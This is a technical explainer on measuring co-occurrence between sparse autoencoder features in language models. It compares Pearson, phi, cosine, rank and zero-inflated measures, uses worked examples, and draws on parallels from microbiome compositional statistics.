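# Measuring association between sparsely active features without spurious links

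## Sparse features, associations and spurious links

A feature association measures how strongly two features inside a language model tend to occur together. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpretability researchers, who study what these vectors represent, often rewrite them in terms of features, each of which ideally tracks one recognizable concept in the text, such as a mention of dogs. From a large sample of text, they then compute the association for every pair among thousands of features and treat pairs with high values as links in a network.

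Because most features are inactive on almost every token, Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line, can miss strong relations between features and indicate others that mean little. A spurious link is a reported association that comes from chance, the arithmetic of the data or a third factor, rather than from the relation the analyst has in mind. Microbial ecologists had the same problem when they tried to work out which bacteria live together, and much of the evidence about which measures fail comes from their work.

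### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite another model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries and computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

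The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than entries in $\mathbf{x}$. Entry $f_j$, which is zero or positive, is the activation of feature $j$ on that token. It sets how much of the feature's direction, a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, goes into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Researchers call the learned set of directions a dictionary. Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ closer to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping most activations at zero. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) express the sparsity requirement as a penalty on the number of nonzero entries in $\mathbf{f}$. The design is based on the assumption that the language model itself represents concepts as directions that add together, with only a few present at once.

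The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros, and its form matters later. The simplest choice sets negative values to zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature's value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token; *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, keeps 50. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

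One Gemma 2 dictionary had about 131,000 features. On a sample of web text, an average of about 134 were active per token, so 99.9% of the values were zero.

A feature's firing rate, the share of tokens on which the feature is above zero, varies widely around the average. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the logarithm of this rate follows roughly a bell curve across features, so rates differ by multiples rather than by small amounts. The training guidelines in *Llama Scope* allow for about 10% of features not firing once in 100,000 tokens and up to 2% firing on more than a tenth of all tokens. Firing rates within one dictionary can therefore differ ten-thousandfold. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of the busiest features do identifiable work, such as tracking position in the text or part of speech,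 so an analyst cannot simply discard them as training noise.

A feature is also distinct from the concept in its label. A language model usually writes the label after seeing some phrases on which the feature fires. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found that many of the labels were inaccurate. An association between two features is evidence about two concepts only to the extent that the features track those concepts.

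### What researchers use associations for

One use of association measures is to group related features. Li and colleagues grouped the features of a Gemma 2 dictionary by how often they fired in the same stretch of text, and obtained one group for code and mathematics and others for English prose. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds a graph from features that occur in the same sentences of a textbook. The regions of the graph correspond to the book's chapters and subchapters, which were not used to build it.

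Associations can also expose biases and accidental patterns in text data. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion in a set of internet comments. In training data for Tulu-3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that mathematical prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. They traced this to answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct", and further tests showed that Tulu-3 had learned to add it.

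A third application is finding where training has split one concept over several narrow features or stored near-copies of the same feature. Features that almost always fire together may be either. Balcells and colleagues traced a chain of such features, for panic and fear, through six successive layers of GPT-2 small, with correlations of at least 0.96 between features in adjacent layers. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* proposes using networks of features to study splitting and merging.

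False links matter more for some of these uses than for others. A few of them barely change a group of several thousand features, but a claim that a dataset pairs insults with a particular religion may depend on a single link.

### Counting co-firing

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000,000 tokens, feature A fires on 1,000 tokens and feature B fires on 10,000. They co-fire, meaning that both are active on the same token, 500 times. Each token falls into one of four cells, depending on which of the two features are active.

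| | B active | B silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A active | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| A silent | 9,500 | 989,500 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If A and B were independent, they would co-fire on about 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 tokens. The observed count is 500, fifty times as many. The association is also asymmetric, because B is active on half of the tokens where A fires, while A is active on only 5% of the tokens where B fires. A single score for the pair combines these two proportions into one number.

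Measures for on/off data combine these four counts in different ways, and their results depend heavily on how they treat the very large count of tokens on which neither feature fires. The simple matching coefficient, one of five measures that Li and colleagues tried, is the share of tokens on which the two features agree, both on or both off. It is 0.990 for A and B, and would be 0.989 for two unrelated features with the same firing rates. Nearly all the agreement comes from tokens on which both features are off, so the coefficient is almost the same whether the association is strong or absent.

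The analyst has to decide what counts as active before filling in the table. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) treats any activation above zero as active, whereas Li and colleagues require a value above 1. Balcells and colleagues point out that maximum activation varies widely between features, so they set the threshold at 20% of each feature's maximum. A higher threshold lowers the firing rates and moves tokens into the "neither" cell.

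The alternative is to keep the magnitudes, as Balcells and colleagues did when they computed Pearson correlation alongside their on/off measures. Magnitudes may separate a passing hint of a concept from a strong instance of it, but it is doubtful that they add much when data are very sparse. Cougoul, Bailly and colleagues (2019), in *Rarity of microbial species*, compared the two approaches on bacteria and found that the scores were more alike for rarer bacteria. In data from honeybees, the on/off and abundance scores had a correlation of 0.78 across pairs. Features are rarer still, which suggests that on/off data lose little, although this would need to be tested on features themselves.

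The other decision is the unit of text in which to count co-firing. Counting by token records only whether two features are active at the same position. A feature for the word "New" and a feature for the word "York" might never be active on the same token, yet appear in the same sentence almost every time. Li and colleagues therefore counted two features as co-firing if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Jiang and colleagues used whole documents, taking each feature's highest activation in the document and converting it to on or off.

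A larger unit also raises the firing rates. If A and B fired at random tokens, A would be active in about 23% of 256-token blocks and B in about 92%, so two rare features would become common. Real firings cluster, which lowers both figures. When the unit is a whole document, two unrelated features can look associated merely because documents differ in length, since a long document has room for more features than a short one. Blocks of equal size avoid this problem.

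### Four sources of spurious links

Chance co-firing is a serious problem because there are so many pairs of features. A dictionary of 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and if every feature fired at random on 100 of 1,000,000 tokens, about 85 million pairs would co-fire at least once. The expected count is only 0.01 per pair, so each of those 85 million would seem to co-fire at least 100 times as often as expected. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten co-firings may be spurious for this reason.

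Any measure that doesn't account for unequal firing rates gives misleading results. A feature unrelated to A that fires on half of all tokens would co-fire with A about 500 times, as often as B does. Unequal rates can also hide a real link. Given the rates of A and B, the Pearson correlation of their on/off data could not exceed about 0.31, even if B fired every time A did.

Quantities that must add up to a fixed total tend to be correlated even if nothing else connects them. In a TopK autoencoder that keeps 50 features per token, each feature that enters the top 50 pushes another out, so even unrelated features tend to be active together slightly less often than independent features would be.

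A shared cause makes two features rise and fall together without any direct relation between them. Jiang and colleagues found that features for question-and-answer text co-occur with features for software in the Pile, a large public collection of documents. This happens because the Pile contains many pages from StackExchange, where people ask questions about programming. More text from the Pile would only confirm the link. The link is spurious if it is used to study how a language model connects questions with code, but not if it is used to study what the Pile contains.

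A link can pass all four of these checks without being causal, and many interpretability researchers want to know whether one feature makes another fire. Two features of the same sparse autoencoder essentially cannot do this on the same token, because the encoder computes both from the same activation vector. They can influence each other only by competing for places in a TopK list. A feature in one layer may make a feature in a later layer fire, and experiments can test this. Balcells and colleagues took inputs on which a feature in one layer and a feature in the next both fired, set the earlier one to zero, held everything else constant and recorded the change in the later one. Pearson correlation matched the size of this effect only weakly. They concluded that their network often indicates causal relations but should be treated primarily as a map of correlations.

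### Why microbiome data are a useful comparison

Ecologists identify the bacteria in a soil or gut sample by sequencing a marker gene from all the DNA in the sample and sorting the sequences into types that stand in for species. This produces a table of counts, with one row per species and one column per sample. The table closely resembles feature data, with species corresponding to features, samples to tokens or documents, and counts to activations. The share of samples in which a species appears, which ecologists call its prevalence, corresponds to a feature's firing rate. Cougoul and colleagues note that most species in such tables are rare.

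About 90% of the entries in a typical table are zero, according to Weiss, Xu and colleagues (2017) in *Normalization and microbial differential abundance strategies depend upon data characteristics*. *Methodological Considerations in Longitudinal Analyses of Microbiome Data* explains that a species with a zero may be absent from the sample, or present in numbers too small for the sequencing to detect. A feature's zero is similarly ambiguous, because the concept may be missing from the text or may have registered too weakly to clear the threshold.

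The total number of sequences in a sample reflects the laboratory process and not the number of microbes, so ecologists usually convert counts into proportions, which must sum to 1. Friedman and Alm (2012), in *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data*, describe vaginal samples in which a single *Lactobacillus* made up so much of the community that whenever its share rose, the shares of all the other bacteria fell together. This produced negative correlations with *Lactobacillus* and positive correlations among the rest, which can arise without any interaction between bacteria. The parallel with features is looser here, because a TopK autoencoder fixes how many features are active but not the sum of their activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder fixes neither.

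Both fields also lack known associations to check results against. Shum-Tim, Islam and colleagues (2026) list the absence of known interaction networks among the main obstacles to checking inferred ones in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Graph Methods for Microbiome Research*. Nobody has a verified list of which features in a language model belong together either.

Kurtz, Müller and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sparse and Compositionally Robust Inference of Microbial Ecological Networks* that microbiome studies typically measure hundreds or thousands of species on only tens to hundreds of samples. A feature study can run millions of tokens through a model, but for rare features this larger sample helps less than its size suggests. Between two layers of GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of feature pairs had ten or fewer co-firings in 2 million tokens, and 86%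 still had so few in 10 million.

Neighbouring tokens also share a topic and a style. Luo and colleagues measured how long the model's activation vector stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fires. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so part of its persistence comes from the document's subject. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) likewise traces correlations between activations at different positions to underlying variables that persist through the text. A million tokens therefore provide less evidence than a million independent samples would. If the 500 tokens on which A and B co-fire all came from 20 documents, the number of independent cases would be nearer 20 than 500.

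## Pearson correlation when most values are zero

Pearson correlation compares how two quantities move around their averages. If $X$ and $Y$ are the activations of two features on the same token, it is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{E[XY]-E[X]\,E[Y]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

where $E$ is the average over all tokens and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. The numerator is the covariance. It is positive when the two features tend to be above average on the same tokens. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the units and keeps $r$ between −1 and 1.

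A sparse feature's average activation is almost zero, so a typical firing is many standard deviations above average, while silence is only slightly below it. Suppose A and B from the running example have an activation of 1 whenever they fire. A then has an average of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.032, so each firing is about 32 standard deviations above average and each silent token only 0.03 below. B's firings are about 10 standard deviations above its average. Pearson correlation is the average, over all tokens, of the product of A's and B's signed distances from their averages, measured in standard deviations. Almost all of the coefficient of 0.156 comes from the 500 tokens where both fire, or one token in 2,000. They contribute 0.157, and the other 999,500 tokens together contribute −0.001.

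### Phi and the range that firing rates allow

With on/off data, $E[XY]$ is the share of tokens on which both features fire, $p_{AB}$, and a feature with firing rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Substituting these into the formula gives the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

A proof in *smartcor* (2026), a work on choosing correlation methods, requires only that each feature fires on at least one token in the sample and is silent on at least one. If a feature never fires in the sample, its variance is zero and phi is undefined.

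The firing rates limit how large or small phi can be. Two features cannot co-fire more often than the rarer one fires, so if A is the rarer, $p_{AB}$ is at most $p_A$. It is at least zero, which two features can reach as long as their rates sum to no more than 1. Inserting these two extremes gives

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B}{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}}\;\le\;\phi\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}.$$

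For A and B, phi can range from −0.003 to 0.315. The observed value of 0.156 looks weak on a scale that ends at 1, but it is about half the maximum possible for this pair. When both features are rare, the upper limit is close to $\sqrt{p_A/p_B}$. Phi therefore cannot exceed about 0.1 when one feature fires 100 times as often as the other, or about 0.01 when it fires 10,000 times as often.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same, and that analysts should not use it to measure dependence. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi is only 0.23, because far more patients recovered than had been vaccinated. For features, the distinction matters when one concept contains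 another. If a feature for poodles fires only where a feature for dogs fires, it depends completely on the dog feature, but phi is low if dogs are much more common than poodles.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) compares dictionaries trained in two ways on Gemma 2 9B. One dictionary had a feature for "flash" in the general sense of something sudden and brief. The other had a feature for Adobe Flash, the software, whose label fitted its activations better than that of any other feature in the Gemma analysis. Phi between the two was only 0.17, which Levinson attributes to the rarity of the software sense. The upper limit on phi makes this plausible, since a feature that fired only where the broader one did, but 3% as often, would score 0.17. Because of this limit, Levinson's statement that changes in firing rates do not by themselves change phi is true only of unrelated features, whose phi is zero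 at any rates.

Negative links are much harder to detect. Levinson also computed phi for about 209 million pairs of features in GPT-2 large, using 35 million tokens. About 76% of the values were negative, the median was about −0.0005, and the most strongly associated pairs reached about 0.13. The average feature in this dictionary fired on 0.3% of tokens, and two features with that rate could not score below −0.003 even if they never fired together. A threshold such as "absolute value above 0.1" would therefore exclude every negative link between such features.

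One correction is to divide the covariance by the largest value that the firing rates allow. Pohle and colleagues recommend this measure, which the ecologist Cole proposed in 1949, and it gives 0.83 for the smallpox data. For A and B it gives 0.49, because B fires on 50% of A's tokens, which is 49% of the way from the 1% expected by chance to the maximum of 100%. The measure can give rare features extreme scores on little evidence. A feature that fires once in the sample, on a token where B is active, scores a perfect 1. For negative links, Cole's measure divides by the most negative covariance possible, so any two rare features that never co-fire score −1, even if the expected number of co-firings was 0.01.

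### Cosine similarity and the silent tokens

Cosine similarity treats each feature's activations over the whole sample as one long vector and measures the angle between two such vectors. Its formula is that of Pearson correlation without the subtraction of averages. For on/off data with $n_A$ and $n_B$ firings and $n_{AB}$ co-firings, it is

$$\cos = \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}.$$

For A and B this is 500 divided by the square root of 10,000,000, or 0.158, against a phi of 0.156. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived the exact connection between the two measures. In the on/off case it becomes

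$$\phi = \frac{\cos-\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{\sqrt{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}}.$$

As the firing rates approach zero, the subtracted term vanishes, the denominator approaches 1, and phi approaches cosine similarity. Egghe and Leydesdorff applied the formula to 24 researchers and 279 papers. Each researcher was cited in 6% to 23% of the papers, and at those rates a cosine of zero corresponded to a Pearson correlation between −0.07 and −0.29. For A and B, a cosine of zero corresponds to a correlation of −0.003.

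Phi and cosine differ again for features that fire often. Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it fires on more than a tenth of all tokens. Two independent features that each fire on exactly a tenth of tokens have a phi of zero but a cosine of 0.1, and at a firing rate of one half the cosine is 0.5. Counting in large blocks of text also raises the cosine, because it raises the firing rates. In 256-token blocks, A and B would have a cosine of about 0.46 if they fired at random and independently of each other.

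The formula also shows how much phi depends on the tokens where neither feature fires. Ecologists regard the equivalent dependence on joint absences as a serious weakness of the measure. Mainali, Bewick and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets*, studied 1,300 bacteria in 286 skin samples, where the median pair was jointly absent from 77% of the samples. They object that phi counts joint absence as evidence of similar needs, although the two species may never have reached the place. They prefer the Jaccard index, which ignores joint absences. The table below keeps the active tokens of A and B fixed and changes only the number of tokens where neither fires.

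| Tokens in sample | Tokens with neither feature active | Phi |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,500 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 20,000 | 9,500 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 89,500 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 989,500 | 0.156 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,989,500 | 0.158 |

In the smaller samples, even the sign of phi depends on the amount of text where neither feature is active. Beyond 100,000 tokens, this amount hardly matters because phi nearly equals the cosine, which does not depend on such text. The ecologists' objection is therefore strong for samples of bacteria and for document-level counts of features, but weak for rare features counted token by token.

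### What magnitudes add

If the activations keep their magnitudes, the lowest possible correlation is still the one that the firing rates set. Cougoul and colleagues proved this for any non-negative data in which the two rates sum to less than 1. Let $\mu_A$ be A's average activation on the tokens where it fires, and $v_A$ the standard deviation of those activations divided by $\mu_A$. Over all tokens, A then has

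$$E[X]=p_A\,\mu_A,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(X)=p_A\,\mu_A^2\,(1+v_A^2-p_A).$$

The product $XY$ is never negative. Its average is smallest when the features never co-fire, because at least one factor is then zero on every token and $E[XY]=0$. The covariance is in that case $-E[X]E[Y]$, the averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ cancel, and

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B}{(1+v_A^2-p_A)(1+v_B^2-p_B)}}.$$

If two features never fire together, their Pearson correlation is lowest when each fires at a constant strength. It then equals the lower limit of phi, which is −0.003 for A and B. Variation in strength moves the correlation closer to zero. If the standard deviation of each feature's nonzero activations equals their mean ($v=1$), the correlation for A and B is only −0.0016.

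For positive links, it helps to split the covariance. Write $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the average activations on co-firing tokens only, and $C$ for the covariance of the two magnitudes on those tokens. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\underbrace{\mu_A\,\mu_B\,(p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B)}_{\text{co-firing}}+\underbrace{p_{AB}\,(m_A m_B-\mu_A\mu_B)}_{\text{strength in company}}+\underbrace{p_{AB}\,C}_{\text{matching magnitudes}}.$$

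The co-firing part is the numerator of phi multiplied by two constants. The strength part is positive if the features fire more strongly together than they do overall. The matching part depends on whether strong activations of one feature go with strong activations of the other on tokens where both are active.

If magnitudes are unrelated to the other feature, only the co-firing part remains, and for rare features the correlation is approximately

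$$r\approx\frac{\phi}{\sqrt{(1+v_A^2)(1+v_B^2)}}.$$

With $v=1$ for both features, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.156 to 0.078, and with $v=2$ to 0.031, even though they co-fire just as often. Ranking pairs by Pearson correlation therefore partly ranks features by how steady their activations are. But if $v=1$ and the two activations are perfectly proportional on the co-firing tokens, the correlation rises back to 0.157. A reader who sees only the correlation cannot tell this pair from one with constant activations and no relation between magnitudes.

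Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *SharedSAE*, when they trained one dictionary for four language models and measured how well each feature's activations correlated between models. A competing method, SPARC, had higher correlations when all four models jointly selected which features could be active on a token. Joint selection forces the models to co-fire, so the correlation partly reflects the selection. When each model selected its own features, SharedSAE had the higher correlations.

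### How a few tokens can dominate

Once magnitudes count, the correlation can approach 1 even for features with very different firing rates, if nearly all of their total activation falls on the same few tokens. Suppose A and B have an activation of 1 every time they fire, except on a single co-firing token where both reach 100. That token raises their correlation from 0.156 to 0.71. If instead only A reaches 100, on a token where B does not fire, the correlation drops to 0.05. Having a million tokens does little to prevent this, because the variance of a sparse feature is a sum over its few firings, and one squared value can outweigh the rest.

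Values this extreme occur inside language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied tokens whose activation vectors are unusually large. In one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, a single direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance of the activation vectors. After the researchers removed the largest 0.8% of vectors, the leading direction accounted for 2.9%.

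These figures describe the model's activation vectors, not pairs of features, but the sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct those same vectors. Delisle and Tan found that about 1% of the features in each of their dictionaries together reconstructed the dominant direction. In Llama 3.1, 62 such features fired almost exclusively on the marker that opens the text. Features like these should correlate strongly with one another in any sample that includes the marker. Leaving out the first position removed the dominance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an analyst would have to filter tokens by the size of their vectors.

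An analyst can also compress the scale by replacing each activation with the logarithm of one plus its value. In the example with two activations of 100, this lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.17. Converting the activations to on/off values removes the problem entirely but discards all differences in strength.

### Rank correlations and ties at zero

Rank correlations are a common remedy for extreme values because they use only the order of the data. Spearman's rho is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. When A's activations are ranked, the 999,000 silent tokens tie for the lowest place, and each is usually given their average rank, about 499,500. The 1,000 firings take ranks 999,001 to 1,000,000. The step from silence to the weakest firing is therefore about 500,000 places, while the step from the weakest to the strongest firing is only 999, so the ranks are very close to on/off data.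 Whatever the magnitudes of A and B, their Spearman correlation lies within about 0.002 of phi. Like phi, it measures whether the two features fire on the same tokens, and it adds almost nothing about strength.

Kendall's tau compares pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if the token with more of A also has more of B, and discordant if it has less. Tau is the probability of a concordant pair minus the probability of a discordant one. Most pairs are neither, because the two tokens tie at zero on at least one of the features. Tau-b corrects for these ties. Pohle and colleagues note that tau-b, Spearman's rho and phi are identical on purely on/off data.

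Perrone, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data*, consider every correction for ties unsatisfactory when so many values are zero. They keep the uncorrected definition and build on an earlier way of splitting it. If magnitudes above zero never tie, the split is

$$\tau = 2(p_{AB}-p_Ap_B)+2p_{AB}\big[p_{A'}(1-2s_A)+p_{B'}(1-2s_B)\big]+p_{AB}^2\,\tau_{\text{both}}.$$

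Here $p_{A'}$ is the share of tokens on which A fires without B, and $s_A$ is the probability that one of A's activations on those tokens exceeds one of its activations on the co-firing tokens. The symbols for B are defined the same way, with A and B swapped, and $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is Kendall's tau on the co-firing tokens alone. Like the covariance, the formula combines how often the features co-fire, how strongly each fires when the other is active, and how well their magnitudes match. For A and B, the co-firing term is 0.00098, the strength term is at most 0.00001 in either direction, and the magnitude term is smaller still.

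These values are tiny because the possible range is tiny. At the firing rates of A and B, uncorrected tau cannot exceed 0.0020. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, give the corresponding formulas for Spearman's rho, which cannot exceed 0.0030 for the same pair. They recommend reporting the attainable range beside the estimate. In data on 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, 94% had made no motor claim and 91% no home claim. Spearman's rho between the two kinds of claim was 0.0031, with a possible range of −0.016 to 0.17. The link is still weak, but less weak than it would be if rho could range from −1 to 1. If the magnitudes of A and B are unrelated, uncorrected tau and rho both reach 49% of their upper limits, the same share as Cole's coefficient.

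Perrone and colleagues left tau-b out of their results because it performed so poorly in their simulations. But they compared it with the true value of uncorrected tau, and tau-b estimates a different quantity. Their finding is therefore no reason to reject tau-b for measuring how nearly two features coincide, though phi gives practically the same answer with much less computation.

### Leaving out the zeros

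Another option is to compute the correlation only on tokens where both features fire. This measures whether stronger activation of one feature goes with stronger activation of the other on those tokens. It does not measure how often the features fire together, so a pair that does so less often than chance would predict can still have a correlation of 0.9 on the few tokens where both fire. The correlation is also very unstable when there are few such tokens. For example, ten pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values give a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty.

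Selecting only tokens where both features are active can itself change the correlation. Each feature's threshold removes its weaker values, which usually weakens any correlation that existed across the full range. A TopK autoencoder can have the opposite effect because both features must exceed the same cutoff on a given token, and that cutoff varies with how strongly the competing features respond. Only large values of A and B survive a high cutoff, while smaller ones also survive a low cutoff, so their magnitudes can rise and fall together even if the two features are unrelated. For example, if the values of A and B are independent and exponentially distributed, each surviving value is the cutoff plus an independent remainder, so the covariance of the surviving values equals the variance of the cutoff. A JumpReLU autoencoder does not produce this effect because each feature's threshold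 is fixed.

Dropping only the tokens on which both features are inactive is worse, because it makes the features look negatively correlated. On every remaining token, if one feature is inactive, the other must be active. A and B have a phi of −0.69 on the 10,500 remaining tokens. Two independent features with the same firing rates would have a phi of −0.99 after the same filtering.

### Models with a separate account of the zeros

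Two-part models describe zeros and magnitudes by separate mechanisms and estimate both from the data. Lin, Cho and colleagues (2023) used such a model in *BZINB Model-Based Pathway Analysis and Module Identification Facilitates Integration of Microbiome* to relate bacteria to chemical compounds in the dental plaque of preschool children. The model first generates two counts that share a random component, which makes them rise together. It then sets some counts to zero, using four fitted probabilities for keeping both counts, setting only the first to zero, setting only the second to zero, or setting both to zero. Lin and colleagues report the correlation between the counts before this step, which estimates how closely the two quantities would be related if the measurement had not lost some values.

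In their simulations, this estimate came closer to the underlying correlation than Pearson or Spearman did. The test suited the model, since in one set of simulations they replaced randomly chosen bacterial counts with zero, so these zeros carried no information about the link. The method cannot detect negative links, because a shared component can only make two counts rise together.

Features fit these assumptions poorly. An autoencoder sets an activation to zero because its value fell below a cutoff, so the zero carries information. Most of the association between sparse features is also in the pattern of zeros. If the magnitudes of A and B were unrelated, a model of this kind could account for their fiftyfold excess of co-firings through the blanking probabilities and give a correlation near zero. Lin and colleagues also define a correlation that includes the blanking. This correlation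 would retain the excess, but they advise against it for bacteria because it made their estimates of the underlying correlation less accurate.

Hidden values also need less reconstruction for features than for bacteria, because the encoder computes a value for every feature on every token before it applies the cutoff. An analyst can record these values and correlate them directly. The coefficient shows whether the two encoder outputs generally rise and fall together across the text. For rare features, though, nearly all tokens lie below both cutoffs, so the coefficient mainly describes variation that the autoencoder discards.

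## How a fixed total creates correlations

Friedman and Alm recall that Karl Pearson warned in 1897 against interpreting "correlations between ratios whose numerators and denominators contain common parts". Even if X, Y and Z are independent, X/Z and Y/Z are correlated, because a large Z makes both ratios small. If the logarithms of X, Y and Z all have variance $v$, the logs of the two ratios each have variance $2v$, and their covariance is $v$ because both contain Z, so their correlation is 0.5.

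Shares of a total are ratios of this kind, except that the divisor also includes X and Y. Statisticians call data compositional if only the ratios between the parts carry information. Percentages are a familiar example, but Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues point out in *Proportionality* (2015) that compositional data do not have to sum to a constant.

### One dominant part

In the following invented example, species D is abundant and varies widely, while E and F are scarce and vary little. The counts of any two species are exactly uncorrelated across the four samples.

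| Sample | D count | E count | F count | D share | E share | F share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 900 | 60 | 60 | 88.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | 60 | 73.2% | 12.2% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 60 | 50 | 73.2% | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 900 | 50 | 50 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The shares of E and F have a correlation of 0.91, and each has a correlation of −0.98 with the share of D, because the shares of E and F fall together whenever D becomes more abundant. An ecologist who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that E and F help each other and that D suppresses both.

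Friedman and Alm checked whether this arithmetic could explain the *Lactobacillus* pattern in their vaginal samples. They replaced each species' count in each sample with a random draw from that species' counts across all samples, which removes any real link between species. The resulting network still had one species with negative correlations to many others. Spearman correlation had the same problem.

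Lovell and colleagues had data on the absolute amounts, in copies per cell, of 3,031 mRNAs, the molecules that carry a gene's instructions, at 16 times after yeast cells lost a key nutrient. In the first three hours, the absolute amounts of 1,399 mRNAs fell while their shares of the total rose. One pair had a strong positive correlation in absolute amounts but almost the opposite correlation in shares. The experiment is an extreme case because its designers wanted the total to change a lot. If the total had stayed constant, shares and absolute amounts would have had the same correlations.

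### Why the covariances sum to a negative number

Suppose $m$ parts $X_1,\dots,X_m$ add up to the same constant $c$ in every sample. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so

$$0=\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,c)=\operatorname{Cov}\Big(X_i,\sum_{j}X_j\Big)=\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

Moving the variance to the other side gives the identity that Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical computation methods for microbiome compositional data network inference*, use to explain the negative trend in such data:

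$$\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=-\operatorname{Var}(X_i).$$

A part that varies must therefore have a negative covariance with at least one other part, though its covariances with others can be positive. The share of E, for example, has a covariance of 15.25 with F and −31.98 with D, in squared percentage points. These add up to −16.73, the negative of E's variance.

If all parts have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the covariances over all $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs sum to $-m\sigma^2$. Dividing by the number of pairs and by $\sigma^2$ gives an average correlation of

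$$\bar r=-\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

This is −1 for two parts, −0.5 for three and about −0.01 for a hundred.

### Sparse autoencoders and expert routers

The following estimates for neural networks are derived from this identity, not taken from published findings. On every token, the on/off values of a TopK autoencoder's features sum to $k$, the number of features it keeps. With 16,384 features that fire equally often, the average phi coefficient between two features is −1/16,383, or about −0.00006, whatever the value of $k$. In the autoencoders that *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes, the sum can be less than $k$ because a feature among the top $k$ stays off if its score is negative.

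The effect is easier to see in the number of co-firings. If every set of $k$ features is equally likely, two features co-fire less often than independent ones by a factor of

$$\frac{1-1/k}{1-1/m}.$$

For $k=50$ and a large dictionary, this factor is 0.98. A and B from the running example would then co-fire by chance about 9.8 times instead of 10, which makes no difference when they actually co-fire 500 times.

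Mixture-of-experts models have far fewer parts to choose from. A router sends each token to a small, fixed number of subnetworks, called experts. With eight equally used experts, the average correlation between their on/off values is −1/7, or −0.14. If the router chooses two experts per token, a pair is active together on 3.6% of tokens on average, compared with 6.25% if the experts were independent. Many routers also fix the sum of the experts' weights. As *LiME* (2026) describes, they turn scores into probabilities, keep the top few and rescale these to add up to 1.

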